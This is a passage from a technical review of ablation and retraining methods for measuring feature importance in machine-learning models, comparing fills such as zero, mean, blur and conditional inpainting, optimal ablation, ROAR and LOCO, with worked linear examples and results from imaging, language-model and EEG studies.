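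Nigri and colleagues compared covering cubes of brain scans with swapping them between patients' and healthy people's scans. For each method, they made one map by changing a single cube at a time and another by changing everything except that cube. If both maps reflect the same importance, they should be strongly negatively correlated. Across four networks, the correlations ranged from −0.36 to −0.64 for swapping and from −0.06 to 0.22 for covering. In one patient, covering also marked an area outside the brain as important.

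A scan with all but one cube covered hardly resembles a brain, so the low correlations may come from those extreme images, and the map made by covering single cubes may be better than they suggest. Still, the concern applies widely. In *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, Munroe, da Silva and colleagues (2024) reviewed 75 studies and warn that when researchers alter a scan, distribution shift may explain a change in the output that the researchers attribute to the region's relevance.

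### When both measures share the error

A model effect estimated with the same implausible values has the same problem. In the model x₁ + c(x₁ − x₂), changing x₂ from 0 to 1 while holding x₁ fixed changes the output by −c. If c is 10, the model effect is −10 and the performance drop is 50, so both measures make x₂ look very important. Both numbers are calculated correctly, but they mislead about how the model reaches its ordinary predictions, because in real rows x₂ never changes without x₁.

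Hooker and Mentch found this kind of agreement in their example with an irrelevant x₂. Their individual conditional expectation curves, one for each case, followed the true relationship fairly well where there were training cases but could depart far from it elsewhere. In the random forest's curves, x₂ appeared to have an effect, just as it did under permutation, so a researcher who used the curves to check the permutation result would have found support for it.

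The Boston regression shows how large the shared error can be. Borgonovo and colleagues computed Shapley values for one entry with a recorded house value of 8.8 and a prediction of 6.0, both in thousands of dollars. The property tax rate received a Shapley value of 448. The method calculated this by combining the entry's values with those of other entries, and for some combinations the model predicted a price of around minus one million dollars.

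With images, the model effect and the performance drop can be calculated from the same pairs of images. This happens if a researcher defines the model effect as the difference between the model's outputs for the original lung and for a blacked-out lung. Comparing the two measures then cannot show whether either one reflects a reaction to black pixels.

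## What should replace the removed region?

Blacking out a lung compares it with a black region, while pasting in another patient's lung compares it with an ordinary lung. A model's output may change a lot under one intervention and hardly at all under the other.

Even simple models depend on the fill in this way. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove that zero fill and added noise favour different rankings of the features in a linear model. Zero fill changes the output by a feature's coefficient times its value. Adding noise changes it by the coefficient times the noise, so the feature's own value doesn't matter. Here is a made-up case, with noise between 0 and 1 that averages ½:

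| Feature | Coefficient | Value | Mean | Output change, zero fill | Output change, mean fill | Average output change, added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 9 | −10 | −1 | +0.5 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 0.4 | −5 | −3 | +2.5 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | +9 | +1.5 |

Region A looks most important under zero fill, C under mean fill and B under noise. All nine numbers are correct, but they measure the effects of different changes to the input.

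Picard and colleagues found the same instability in a trained image classifier. They compared more than 15 attribution methods, which score each pixel by its importance. For each method, they overwrote the highest-scoring pixels first and measured how fast the output fell. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on what replaced the pixels.

### A catalogue of fills

| Fill | What goes | What stays or enters | Model effect it corresponds to |
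|---|---|---|---|
| Zero or black | The original values | A value that may mean something to the model | This region compared with zero or black |
| Mean or median | Differences between cases | A typical value, which may be one that no real case has | This region compared with an average one |
| Blur | Fine detail | Large shapes and overall brightness | The effect of the fine detail |
| Added noise | Part of the signal | The rest of the signal, plus a random pattern | Sensitivity to disturbance |
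| Marginal fill | The link between the region and the rest of the case | A real value from another case, which may be impossible here | This region compared with a randomly chosen case's |
| Conditional fill or inpainting | Whatever the other regions don't reveal | Whatever they do reveal | The effect of the region's unique information |
| Deleting tokens | The item itself | A shorter input, or one with a gap | The region present compared with absent, if the model can handle absence |

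*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a model's internal components, even though it seems neutral to people. Sometimes the choice of replacement makes little difference. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), replacing a language model's weights with zero or with their overall mean gave similar results because the mean was close to zero. In an ultrasound image, however, setting pixels to zero leaves a black patch that is itself a signal, so *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) replaces the removed region with pixels sampled from elsewhere in the scan.

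Replacing a feature with its mean can create an impossible value. Many models take marital status as several columns of 0s and 1s, and mean fill would make someone 0.5 married, 0.3 single and 0.2 divorced. In *BASED-XAI*, Hameed, Au-Yeung and colleagues (2022) recommend replacing the whole group of columns with a valid category, such as the most common one. They also compared three fills on five tabular datasets: the median, a marginal fill, and the value furthest from the original. The furthest values often pushed performance below that of a model trained on shuffled labels, and by their measure this problem was about three times as large as with the other two fills. Since the model trained on shuffled labels had learned nothing useful, lost information alone is unlikely to explain such a fall.

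*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses blur because it adds fewer sharp edges than a block of colour. But Covert and colleagues argue that blur doesn't fully remove a region, since large, smooth objects such as mountains stay visible. On a chest X-ray, blurring might erase the thin line at the edge of a collapsed lung but leave the large dark area of trapped air.

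Deleting part of the input works only for models that process it as a set or sequence of items, called tokens. In *Many Brains, One Geometry*, Khajehnejad, Tronti and colleagues (2026) trained such a model to identify which picture a person was looking at from a brain scan, with one token for each of 379 brain regions. The right picture was among the model's top ten guesses 15.4% of the time. Masking all the tokens from the regions that process objects lowered this by 4.8 percentage points, and masking the early visual areas lowered it by 3.5. This method avoids adding a black patch to the input, but a model trained without missing tokens may still react to the gap.

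Deleting words from text can also change the meaning of what remains. Removing "not" from "not good" leaves an ordinary phrase with the opposite meaning. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compared five ways of removing the same randomly chosen words from a classifier's input. The two best were replacing each word with a special "mask" token and blocking the model's attention to it. Cutting the words out and closing the gap lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than blocking attention did, and replacing them with zeros lowered it by up to 10.5 points more than the mask token did.

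The choice of replacement value matters most when nearly everything is replaced. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) tested a small set of components in a language model with zero, mean and random replacement values. When it replaced the set itself, the results differed by at most seven points. When it replaced everything else, the model kept its prediction in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with random values. A sufficiency test, which replaces everything outside the set, therefore needs more than one type of replacement value.

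### Marginal or conditional fill

The choice between marginal and conditional averaging, which gave two definitions of a region's effect, returns here as a choice between fills. The trade-off is easy to calculate for two features, x₁ and x₂, that follow a normal distribution with variance 1 and have a correlation of ρ. Suppose a linear model has learned the true relationship and multiplies x₁ by b. Then

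**rise in squared loss under marginal fill = 2b²**

**rise in squared loss under conditional fill = 2b²(1 − ρ²)**

The factor 1 − ρ² is the share of x₁'s variance that x₂ doesn't reveal. With b = 1:

| Correlation | Loss rise, marginal fill | Loss rise, conditional fill | Mismatch between x₁ and x₂ under marginal fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | Normal |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 times normal |
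| 0.9 | 2 | 0.38 | 3.1 times normal |
| 0.99 | 2 | 0.04 | 10 times normal |

The last column shows the typical distance between x₁ and the value predicted from x₂, relative to that distance in real cases. At a correlation of 0.99, marginal fill measures the model's full response to x₁, but on cases far more unusual than any in the training data. Conditional fill produces realistic cases but barely changes x₁. Any realistic fill has this limitation, because a value that is plausible given x₂ must be close to the one it replaces.

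The linear model handles strange cases correctly, so here the marginal figure is a good measure of how much it uses x₁. For a random forest or neural network, the same figure may also include extrapolation errors.

Inpainting images has a similar problem. Picard and colleagues discuss a classifier that is supposed to tell huskies from wolves but relies on snow in the background. If a researcher removes the snow and uses an image generator to fill the hole, the generator adds more snow because some remains in the rest of the image. The performance drop is then close to zero, even though the classifier uses little besides the snow. If the researcher removes the animal instead, the generator may fill that hole with snow too, which adds to the evidence the classifier relies on.

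Asking the generator for "no drain" can avoid this. If asked only for "a plausible chest", it may restore the drain, because a nearby dressing or collapsed lung makes one likely. The explicit request specifies whether the drain is present, as in the experiments that painted drains into and out of X-rays. The researcher can then compare the X-ray with and without the drain, and only has to check that nothing else changed.

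Plausible values can also mislead a model more than implausible ones. The conditional fill that Hase and colleagues tested drew replacement words from a language model and averaged the classifier's predictions over them. The classifier's accuracy was often more than 10 points lower with this fill than with the best method. Hase and colleagues take lower accuracy as a sign that the altered inputs are further from the training data. Another explanation is that the language model wrote fluent sentences with a different meaning, which the classifier judged correctly.

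Picard and colleagues tested 11 fills. They measured how much information each one removed by how much it lowered the classifier's output scores. They also measured how far the altered images were from the training images in the classifier's internal representation. Among the existing fills, those that removed more information also produced images further from the training images. Most of the existing fills weren't neutral either, since the classifier still confidently named a class when the whole image was fill.

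They instead generate a fill image for each model, adjusting it until the activity entering the model's last layer is as close to zero as possible. This fill removed more information than other fills that were equally strange. It looks very different between models, which supports their view that what counts as blank depends on the model.

### Optimal ablation

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson also let the model determine the fill, but they choose it by its effect on the output. They replace a component's value with the single constant, the same for every input, that changes the model's predictions least:

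**a\* = the value of a that minimises the average loss between f(x with R set to a) and f(x)**

The loss compares the model's predictions after ablation with its original predictions rather than with the true labels, so the result is closer to a model effect than to a performance drop. In practice, the constant starts at the mean and is adjusted step by step to reduce the loss.

The fill can be chosen to minimise the model's loss. The aim is to limit spoofing, where the fill misleads the model, and so isolate the effect of deleting the region's information. Suppose a model relies on one region to tell two kinds of scan apart, and is always certain and right. If a fill leads the model to treat the region as missing, it should give each answer a probability of ½, and the log loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the fill comes from the other kind of scan, the model is certain of the wrong answer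 and the log loss is infinite. Both fills remove the same information, so the difference comes from spoofing.

Li and Janson prove that no fill chosen without looking at the input can give a smaller loss than the best constant. A random fill's expected loss is an average of the losses from the constants it draws, so it can't be smaller than the smallest of them. If another input-independent fill gives a larger loss than the best constant, they attribute the whole excess to spoofing.

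For a linear model with squared loss, the best constant to replace a region with is its mean. Permuting the region raises the loss twice as much as filling it with the mean, so by this definition half of the performance drop from permutation is spoofing.

The excess was much larger in a real network. Li and Janson individually ablated 156 components of GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about Mary and John. They compared the results with those of a counterfactual fill, which takes the component's value from the same sentence with different names and so changes little besides the names.

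| Fill | Loss under optimal ablation as a share of the loss under this fill (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual fill |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Value from a random sentence | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

Spoofing therefore accounted for almost nine-tenths of the loss under zero fill for the typical component. Optimal ablation also produced the component ranking closest to that of the counterfactual fill. This is useful because a counterfactual fill requires someone to design a matching sentence for every input, which is impossible for many tasks.

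Li and Janson also applied the method to part of an input. They asked a larger model to complete facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. The average probability of the correct answer fell from 30.6% to 12.3% when they added noise to the words naming the subject, and to 8.7% when they replaced them with a constant. The noise probably left some information about the subject intact.

Optimal ablation doesn't remove all spoofing, because a neutral value may not exist. In the earlier model x₁ + c(x₁ − x₂), the two columns always match in real data. The best constant for x₂ is ½, which changes every output by c/2. If c is 10, the average squared change is 25, compared with 50 for shuffling. x₂ still looks very important, even though x₁ contains the same information.

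The constant could also activate a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use, which would make the component seem less important than it is. Li and Janson think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because idle mechanisms would waste the model's capacity. I'm less confident of this, because later components often changed their behaviour after an ablation in the self-repair experiments.

### Training the model to expect gaps

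Another remedy is to change the model so that it can handle inputs with missing regions. Hase and colleagues give an unusual argument for it. They argue that, for one fixed model, the cause of a performance drop is clear, because the output changed when someone replaced the features. This is their reply to the common complaint that implausible inputs make it unclear whether the drop comes from lost information or from distribution shift.

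Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to tell them what the model learned from data, but the result can depend largely on other things. Suppose a classifier learns to label single words as positive or negative, and a researcher then replaces a word with the mask token, which never appeared in training. Every measurement of importance now depends on the classifier's output for that token, and that output comes largely from the network's random initial weights and the settings its designers chose.

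Hase and colleagues added an ablated copy of every training example, with the same label. Each copy kept a randomly chosen 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. Models trained this way were up to 22.9 points more accurate on ablated inputs than ordinary models, and the differences between ways of replacing the removed words almost disappeared. Accuracy on intact inputs fell by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets.

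However, this special training produces a different model, and the importance of its inputs can change. Hase and colleagues searched for the words whose removal most reduced a model's confidence. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions, removing these words lowered confidence by 73 points for ordinary models and 48 points for specially trained ones. Hase and colleagues think such words are easier to find for ordinary models because strange inputs tend to push those models' confidence towards 0 or 1.

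Li and Janson suggest another reason, which is that training with parts missing, like dropout, encourages redundancy. Both explanations predict smaller drops, so we can't distinguish them with this comparison.

The training also changes what the fill means. Covert and colleagues note that a model trained with log loss on inputs with gaps learns to estimate the probability of the outcome given the remaining inputs. A blank then works like a conditional fill and hides the importance of matching columns in the same way.

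This remedy suits a developer who plans to use the specially trained model anyway. A hospital that wants to know how its existing model works would get results about a different model.

### Attributions and ablations in a model of the fly brain

Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, measured how much a mismatch between reference values can distort a comparison. He used flyvis, a motion-detecting network whose wiring follows that of the fruit fly's visual system. The network has 604 types of connection, few enough for Dhawan to ablate each one separately and measure how much the output changed. He did this in ten trained versions of the network and for two kinds of moving pattern.

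Dhawan replaced the current through a connection with zero, with its average during other films, or with the current that flowed during the second pattern. He then tested whether edge attribution patching, a fast attribution method, could predict the measured effects. This method multiplies how steeply the output responds to a connection by the size of the change that the ablation would make. That change is the whole current for zero fill, but only the difference between the current and its average for mean fill.

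| Attribution calculated for | Fill used in the ablation | Average rank correlation | AUC for finding the 20 largest effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0.893 | 0.927 |
| Zero | Mean | 0.126 | 0.933 |
| Mean | Mean | 0.872 | 0.970 |
| Zero | Current from the other pattern | 0.123 | 0.943 |
| Current from the other pattern | Current from the other pattern | 0.788 | 0.961 |

With mean replacement, the correlation between attribution and ablation was 0.872 when both used the same reference value, and 0.126 when attribution used zero instead. Most of the difference between the methods' results in the second case came from comparing the connections with different reference values, but a researcher who saw only that correlation might conclude that the two methods give conflicting accounts of how the network works.

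Many of the 604 effects were close to zero, and their order was partly numerical noise. This noise doesn't explain the gap, because matching raised the correlation from 0.132 to 0.783 among the connections with larger effects.

The mismatch could make the full ranking almost meaningless, but it did much less harm to the search for the most important connections. The AUC in the last column exceeded 0.9 in every row. For mean replacement, the method's top 20 contained about 10 of the true top 20 without matching and 13 with it.

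Even when matched, integrated gradients, the step-by-step method described earlier, reached an average correlation of only about 0.48 for mean replacement. All these results concern connections inside one kind of network, where the reference values differed a great deal. The mismatch would matter less for an input whose mean is close to zero.

FlyHack also shows how a mean can leak information. Dhawan first tried replacing each current with its average during the same film. With this fill, a handful of connections seemed enough to reproduce the network's behaviour in 16 of 20 cases. But in 13 of those 16, the connections didn't include any path from the eye to the output, so they couldn't have carried information about the film. That information came from the averages, which differed from film to film. A mean used as a fill should therefore be calculated from other cases.

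### One reference value for both measures

A performance drop and a model effect are comparable only if both use the same reference value. If a researcher blacks out a drain to measure the drop but paints it out realistically to measure the effect, a disagreement between the two measures may be due entirely to the black pixels. The simplest solution is to make one set of altered inputs, run the model on them once, and calculate both measures from the same outputs.

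If the fill is random, both measurements should also use the same random draws. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compares a component's effect in an intact network with its effect after another ablation, and uses the same randomly drawn replacement values in both conditions so that chance variation between draws isn't mistaken for a real difference.

Hameed and colleagues seem to recommend against matching an attribution method's reference value to the ablation's fill. They vary the two separately because they want to find the best attribution method, and matching could confound that comparison. Picard and colleagues prove that a test with zero fill favours methods that compare with zero, so a fair comparison needs several fills. Someone asking whether a performance drop tracks a causal effect wants to remove this source of disagreement, and should match the reference value to the fill.

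Matching makes the comparison fair, but both measures can still reflect the model's reaction to the fill. Repeating the whole comparison with a second fill, such as the same region from another patient, helps to reveal this. For example, a lung region might rank high on both measures when filled with black pixels and low on both when filled with another patient's lung. The measures agree under each fill, but the model may not be using anything specific to this patient's lung.

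## Does retraining the model after removal settle the matter?

Training a model on inputs with regions removed makes it less sensitive to the values that fill those regions, but also makes it a different model. Some researchers go further and train a new model from scratch for each ablation, so that any remaining drop in accuracy should come from the missing information.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, turned this idea into a widely used test called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. (Sara Hooker led this work. The Hooker of Hooker and Mentch is Giles Hooker.) ROAR compares attribution methods as follows:

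1. Use an attribution method to score every pixel in every training and test image.
2. In each image, overwrite the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour. Do this separately for 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and repeat this five times.
4. Measure the new networks' average accuracy on the altered test images.

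The lower the accuracy, the better the attribution method is supposed to be. As a control, the same procedure removes pixels at random.

The best-known result comes from a control that replaces pixels at random. With 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs replaced, a network trained on intact images was right only 0.5% of the time. New networks trained on the altered images reached 63.53% accuracy, compared with 76.68% for networks trained and tested on clean images. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore held most of the information the task required, so missing information explains little of the original network's drop in accuracy.

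ROAR leaves two possible explanations for the 63-point gap between the old and new networks. The grey pixels may have disrupted the old network, or the old network may have relied on fine detail that the new networks learned to do without.

The attribution methods did surprisingly badly. Removing the 90% of pixels that integrated gradients scored highest left accuracy at 68.20%, which is less damage than removing pixels at random. SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages squared slopes over noisy copies of the image, did much better and lowered accuracy to 11.09%.

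### Sixteen features and a shared disturbance

Hooker and colleagues also tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which contained any signal about the label. All 16 also contained the same random noise, in different amounts. They fitted a linear model by least squares, then removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 that had no signal. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held up until 75% of the features were gone and only the four with signal were left.

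They conclude that ablation without retraining makes a useless ranking look good, but a least-squares model has a reason to use the 12 features. Suppose x₁ is signal plus noise and x₂ is the noise alone. Then x₁ − x₂ is pure signal, and overwriting x₂ ruins the output, even though x₂ by itself carries no information about the label. A new model could manage without the 12 features because the other four mixed signal and disturbance in different proportions, so it could combine them to cancel the disturbance. Ablation without retraining correctly showed that the old model used the 12 features, and retraining correctly showed that a new model didn't need them.

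ROAR can also miss informative features. If several features are fully redundant with one another, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. Hooker and colleagues suggest removing features in stages and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy. This can reveal that a redundant group exists, but not which of its members the original model used.

### What a new model would lose

A linear model shows what retraining measures. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and that the outcome is x₁ + x₂ plus noise. The model trained before removal has learned both coefficients correctly, so it outputs x₁ + x₂.

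A new model trained without x₁ can use only x₂. The best prediction of x₁ from x₂ is 0.9x₂, so the new model learns to return 1.9x₂. Its extra error is x₁ − 0.9x₂, the part of x₁ that x₂ can't predict, which has a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The retraining drop, measured as a rise in squared loss, is therefore 0.19.

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, give the general formula for a linear model:

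**retraining drop = b² × variance of the feature that the other features cannot predict**

Here b is the feature's coefficient. The table compares this with ablating x₁ in the old model:

| Measure for x₁ | Unrelated features | Correlation of 0.9 | Exact duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in output when x₁ rises by 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss rise, mean fill | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss rise, permutation | 2 | 2 | 2 |
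| Loss rise, random conditional fill | 2 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Loss rise, conditional-mean fill | 1 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Loss rise, retraining | 1 | 0.19 | 0 |

The old model computes the same function in all three columns. Only the relation between the features changes, and retraining follows that relation.

The last two rows match because conditional-mean fill replaces x₁ with 0.9x₂. The old model then outputs 1.9x₂, the same as the new model. The match extends beyond linear models. According to *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024), refitting an optimal model without a feature gives the same predictions as averaging that feature out conditionally, under squared loss or log loss.

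Verdinelli and Wasserman call the influence of the other features on the retraining drop "correlation distortion". They accept that zero is the right answer for a duplicated feature if the aim is to measure how much performance would drop without it, but they worry that readers will take zero to mean that the prediction doesn't depend on the feature. They suggest dividing the drop by the variance in the feature that the other features can't predict. In the example this gives 0.19/0.19 = 1, the squared coefficient. For an exact duplicate it gives 0/0, and they think it reasonable to say that the feature's importance can't be estimated. In nonlinear models the division reduces the distortion but doesn't generally remove it.

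They also suggest leaving out groups of features, each built by starting with one feature and adding those most correlated with it. In the example, performance drops by 0.19 when x₁ or x₂ is left out alone and by 3.8 when both are left out, which is ten times the sum of the separate drops.

Retraining provides some evidence about the old model. If the old model ignored a region, overwriting the region wouldn't change its accuracy, and a new model could learn the same rule. So if new models consistently do worse without the region, the old model probably used it. The drop from ablating the old model with the same fill is at least as large as the retraining drop, provided that the new model does at least as well on the altered inputs as the old one would. A retraining drop of zero leaves open whether the old model used the region.

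The drop also depends on the kind of model. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* describes classifiers that separate gamma rays from other particles by the flashes of light they cause in the atmosphere. The score was a quality factor, which rises when a classifier keeps more gamma rays or rejects more of the other particles. With several telescopes, retraining without the width of the flash lowered a random forest's score by 1.44, from 5.79. The score of LightGBM, another method based on decision trees, fell by only 0.13, from 6.73. LightGBM could apparently get most of the same information from other features.

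The same chapter recommends retraining because it shows how much performance would drop if a feature were unavailable. An observatory deciding which measurements to keep needs to know this.

### Leave-one-covariate-out and its tests

Statisticians call the single-feature version leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) proposed it as a measure of importance that doesn't assume the model is correct. The procedure fits one model with all the features and another without feature j, using the same training cases. For each new case, it then calculates

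**excess error = |outcome − prediction without j| − |outcome − prediction with j|**

If the excess errors tend to be above zero, the feature helped. A rank test such as Wilcoxon's can check this without assuming the errors are normally distributed.

An input that has no effect on the outcome can still have a statistically significant importance score. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, ran this test on random forests with 5,000 simulated cases. The outcome was 2x₁ + x₃ plus a little noise. x₂ was correlated with x₁ but had no effect on the outcome, and x₄ was unrelated to the outcome and to the other inputs. The estimated importances were 0.753 for x₁, 0.002 for x₂, 0.498 for x₃ and 0.004 for x₄. Yet x₄ had a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻³³, even after correction for multiple tests.

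A default setting may explain this. At each split, the software they used normally considers a random selection of features, whose size is the square root of the number of features, rounded down. With four features it considers two, but with three it considers only one. Leaving out any feature, even a useless one, would therefore make the trees more random and slightly less accurate. The test correctly detected that the second forest was worse, but missing information may not have been the reason.

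Burk and colleagues distinguish between how one fitted model uses a feature, how much a learning method benefits from it, and how much it would add to the best possible prediction. Testing two fitted forests on new cases doesn't show how the result would vary with other training data. Measuring this variation requires retraining on repeated splits of the data, and the results aren't independent because the splits share cases. Burk and colleagues offer a correction that widens the confidence intervals, but note that nobody has specifically studied how well it works for LOCO.

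For the best possible prediction, a LOCO value of zero raises a technical problem. *Comparing Model-agnostic Feature Selection Methods through Relative Efficiency* (2025) gives conditions under which the estimate is approximately normal in large samples, and uses this to test whether the true value is zero. But Verdinelli and Wasserman point out that the usual normal approximation fails at exactly zero. Under squared loss, LOCO is the average squared difference between two predictions, and when the true difference is zero, the estimate's spread shrinks much faster than usual as the sample grows. They describe three remedies, all of which they call ad hoc: estimating two parts of the quantity on separate data, adding random noise to the estimate, and widening the confidence interval. Each makes it harder to detect small effects.

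*Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025) notes that two perfectly correlated variables both have a true LOCO value of zero, so even a perfect test would not help with redundancy.

### Scattered pixels and solid blocks

In images, the shape of the removed region strongly affects how much of its variance the remaining pixels can predict. Scattered missing pixels each have intact neighbours of much the same colour, whereas pixels in the middle of a large missing block have none.

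Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, measured the difference on photographs of birds. They removed either random pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area, then retrained:

| Share of the image removed | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Neither choice uses any information about a model, yet ROAR would rate the rectangle as a far better explanation.

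Song and colleagues then blurred the maps produced by attribution methods, which makes the removed pixels clump together. Blurring a finished map can't add information about the model, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three image collections. It also improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons under ROAD, a variant that other researchers designed to reduce such distortions. Among unblurred maps, smoothness alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy, depending on the images and the share of pixels removed.

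This casts some doubt on the success of SmoothGrad-Squared. Hooker and colleagues observed that it tended to remove whole objects, while the weaker methods removed more scattered pixels. Its success may come from identifying the pixels that the network used, or from removing pixels in large clumps. Random blobs of similar shape would be a fairer control than scattered pixels.

### Keeping the important pixels instead

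Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, found another reason why good attribution methods can do badly under ROAR. Many methods give negative scores to pixels that count against a class. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so the negatively scored ones stay in the image, and they can be very informative.

Suppose a pen stroke appears in 40 images of one digit and 60 images of another. In images of the second digit, the stroke supports the correct answer, so it gets a positive score and ROAR removes it. In images of the first digit, it counts against the correct answer, so it gets a negative score and stays. The removal raises the chance that an image with the stroke shows the first digit from 40% to 100%, and the new network learns to use the stroke to identify that digit.

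Cai and colleagues propose keeping the highest-scoring pixels and removing the rest, so that higher accuracy after retraining means a better explanation. They tested both versions with integrated gradients on handwritten digits (MNIST) and two sets of photographs (CIFAR-10 and STL-10):

| Pixels left in each image | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10% | 78.6% | 63.3% | 60.2% |
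| Lowest-scoring 10% (ROAR) | 97.0% | 79.5% | 60.7% |
| Highest-scoring 10% (proposed test) | 99.0% | 83.9% | 72.0% |
| All | 99.0% | 94.4% | 80.9% |

Integrated gradients does better than two simpler methods on the new test across all three datasets, as Cai and colleagues expected from theory. But on the digits, the pixels that integrated gradients scored lowest were still enough for 97% accuracy. An attribution map explains the score for one class, so the choice of pixels can itself reveal the class. This leak can also affect the new test, where it would make an attribution method look better instead of worse.

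They also suggest briefly training the old network's last layer further instead of retraining the whole model. This is about 100 times faster and leaves the rest of the old network unchanged, so the result depends more on what that network had already learned. It still tests whether the kept pixels are useful. In this version, integrated gradients did well on most networks but no better than chance on one large transformer. Cai and colleagues attribute this to a flaw in integrated gradients. That is plausible but awkward, because they had treated the method's high ranking elsewhere as evidence for their test.

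### Is retraining causal "by construction"?

Deshmukh, Brenner and colleagues (2026), in *Gate-Based Feature Importance in Simulation-Based Inference for EEG*, make the strongest claim for retraining. They write that it measures each feature's causal contribution "by construction" and use it as the standard for judging a method that needs less computation.

They simulated EEG, the electrical activity that scalp electrodes record, using a model of a small patch of the brain with four adjustable parameters. They then trained networks to infer the parameters from seven summary statistics of the signal. They retrained without each statistic in turn and recorded how far R², the share of the parameters' variation that the network explained, fell from its value of 0.791 with all seven. They also used a method that needed less computation, which multiplied each statistic by a learned gate between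 0 and 1 and took the average size of the result as that statistic's importance.

| Statistic | Fall in R² after retraining | Rank by retraining | Rank by gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total signal power | 0.210 | 1 | 7 |
| Kurtosis | 0.042 | 2 | 6 |
| Skewness | 0.041 | 3 | 4 |
| Hjorth complexity | 0.041 | 4 | 3 |
| Hjorth mobility | 0.031 | 5 | 1 |
| Dominant frequency | 0.012 | 6 | 2 |
| Spectral slope | 0.002 | 7 | 5 |

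The two rankings had an average correlation of −0.61 over nine training runs. Deshmukh and colleagues conclude that gates are unreliable measures of causal importance.

The claim about causality is right in the sense that withholding a statistic from training is an intervention on the training process, and the fall in R² is its effect on the accuracy of the resulting networks. The statistic's effect on the output of a network that has already learned to use it is a separate quantity, and the exact duplicates in the linear example show that the two can differ completely. Leaving out either duplicate and retraining doesn't lower R², while raising either one by 1 raises the old model's output by 1.

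The conclusion holds up for total signal power. Networks without it reached an R² of about 0.58, while the gated networks reached 0.792, so the gated networks must have used signal power even though they gave it the lowest rank. A small gate value doesn't prevent this, because later layers can scale the gated input back up.

The evidence is weaker for the statistics with small drops. Hjorth mobility, roughly the signal's average frequency, overlaps with dominant frequency, so a new network trained without one may be able to use the other. The gate ranked these two highest, and the gated networks may have relied on them. If so, some of the disagreement would come from redundancy rather than a fault in the gate. Retraining without both statistics would show whether they can replace each other, and overwriting each one in the trained gated networks would show how much those networks use it.

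## What have studies found that measured both?

Few studies report both a performance drop and a model effect for the same input region. Weng and colleagues did so for chest drains, and found that flipping the drains changed the most biased classifier's predictions but not its AUC. Their experiment covered only one object in one kind of image. Comparing how the two measures rank regions requires both numbers for every region, calculated with the same fill, and published work on images, medical signals and brain recordings almost never reports them. Most of the evidence comes from the internal components of networks and from simulations with a known answer.

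### Tests on inputs

*A deep learning based approach identifies regions more relevant than resting‐state networks* comes fairly close to measuring both. Its model predicts general intelligence from brain scans taken at rest. Ablating any single brain region left the model's performance unchanged. Ablating a whole resting-state network, a group of regions whose activity rises and falls together, changed performance no more than ablating random groups of regions of the same size.

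The researchers also calculated each region's saliency, which reflects how strongly the output responds to small changes in that region. Ablating a group of the regions whose saliency varied most over time significantly lowered performance, so the two measures agreed about these regions. This doesn't show that they agree in general, because regions with steady saliency might matter just as much.

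Hand-built networks let researchers check attribution methods against a known answer. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) describes two such networks, which read a string of symbols and accept it if it contains any of four subsequences. Deleting a symbol always leaves a valid string, so ablation doesn't create impossible inputs. The test counts how many deletions a method needs before the string contains none of the four subsequences, and fewer is better. Each step deletes the symbol with the highest attribution score and then recalculates the scores.

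Two networks perform the same task, but one stores its progress as a state and the other uses counters. In the state-based network, three common attribution methods, including the plain gradient of the output, gave a nonzero score only to the last symbol and did about as badly as random deletion. Occlusion, which removes each symbol and records the change in output, did considerably better, but it has an advantage because the test uses the same operation. In the counter-based network, integrated gradients came close to the best possible result. A method's agreement with ablation can therefore depend on how a network computes its answer.

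Some studies measure only the output. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, blurring the image areas that activated selected internal features lowered the correct class's probability by 0.321, compared with 0.060 for random areas. This is good evidence that blurring these areas affects the model's output, but it doesn't show how many classifications changed.

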